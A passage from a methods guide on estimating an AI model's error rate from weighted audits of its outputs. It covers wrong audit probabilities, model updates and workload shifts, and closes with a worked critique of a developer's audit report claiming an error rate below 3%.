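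Wrong probabilities can also make the diagnostics look good. Suppose an analyst knows only that design C audited 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and assigns each output a probability of 0.10. The average weight is then 1 and the effective sample size is 1,000, both ideal, but the estimate of 18.3% is wrong. Li also found that when the probability model was nearly constant, settings with a higher estimated effective sample size had larger errors. In design C, the table of bands would reveal the mistake, because it would show about 910 audits of flagged outputs, while a probability of 0.10 implies 100.

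If the rule for choosing audits was fixed within known bands, the analyst can recover usable probabilities by dividing the number of audits in each band by the number of outputs. If the rule was adaptive, the analyst needs the saved code, seeds and history to replay the audit. Estimates that combined weights with predictions were almost unaffected in Li's tests, but they depend on good predictions when the probabilities are wrong. If none of these methods is available, a reader who believes that every reconstructed probability is right to within a factor of two should allow the same factor for the estimate, so 2.9% becomes a range of 1.45% to 5.8% before sampling error.

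### A model or workload that changes

If an update halfway through the audit raises the unflagged error rate from 1% to 3%, the overall rate rises from 2.9% to 4.7%. The weighted estimate centres on the average, 3.8%, which is not the error rate of either version. Design B would find about two unflagged errors before the update and seven after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditor should therefore start a new estimate at every known update, because the audit results may not show the change.

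The old audits remain useful when only the mix of cases changes. Ao and colleagues suggest estimating performance within each class of cases and combining the results according to the target mix. If the share of flagged cases doubles to 20% and the error rates stay at 20% for flagged cases and 1% for the rest, the overall rate becomes 4.8%. This method fails for an entirely new class. If cases from such a class make up 5% of the new workload and the error rate on the others is still 2.9%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 7.8% until someone audits the new class.

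### A sample report and a reader's verdict

A developer submits the following report on an audit under design C and claims that the model's error rate is below 3%.

| Item | Reported |
|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000, from one month and one model version, none left out |
| Audit rule | Fixed: 0.91 if flagged, 0.01 otherwise |
| Floor | 0.01 |
| Flagged band | 1,000 outputs, 908 selected, 908 completed, 182 errors |
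| Unflagged band | 9,000 outputs, 88 selected, 81 completed, 0 errors |
| Auditors | One per case, no second reviews |
| Stopping rule | End of the month, set in advance |
| Estimate | 2.0%, plain weighting, no cap |
| Interval | 1.7% to 2.3%, normal, 95% |

The arithmetic is right, since 182/0.91 = 200 errors. The numbers selected are close to the expected 910 and 90, and the completed audits' average weight of 0.91 is within one standard deviation of 1. The stopping rule also suits an interval that assumes a fixed length.

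The interval is not credible. The audit found no unflagged errors, but finding just one would have raised the estimate by a percentage point, almost seven times the standard error of 0.15 points. The effective sample size of only 102 also suggests that the interval is unreliable.

The reader should first ask for the seven missing unflagged audits. Each could add one percentage point to the estimate, which would be 9.0% if all seven found errors. If none did, the upper limit would still be 5.0%, as calculated earlier for a run of design C without unflagged errors. If auditors detect only 80% of errors, that limit rises to about 6.3%.

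To support a rate below 3%, the developer would need to audit about 270 random unflagged outputs and find no errors. If 1% of those outputs are errors, as in the running example, the chance of finding none is only 7%. The actual rate in the example is 2.9%, so the developer's claim is true, but this audit is far too small to establish it. Once the missing audits are in and a second reviewer has confirmed a sample of the labels, the reader could accept a rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%.
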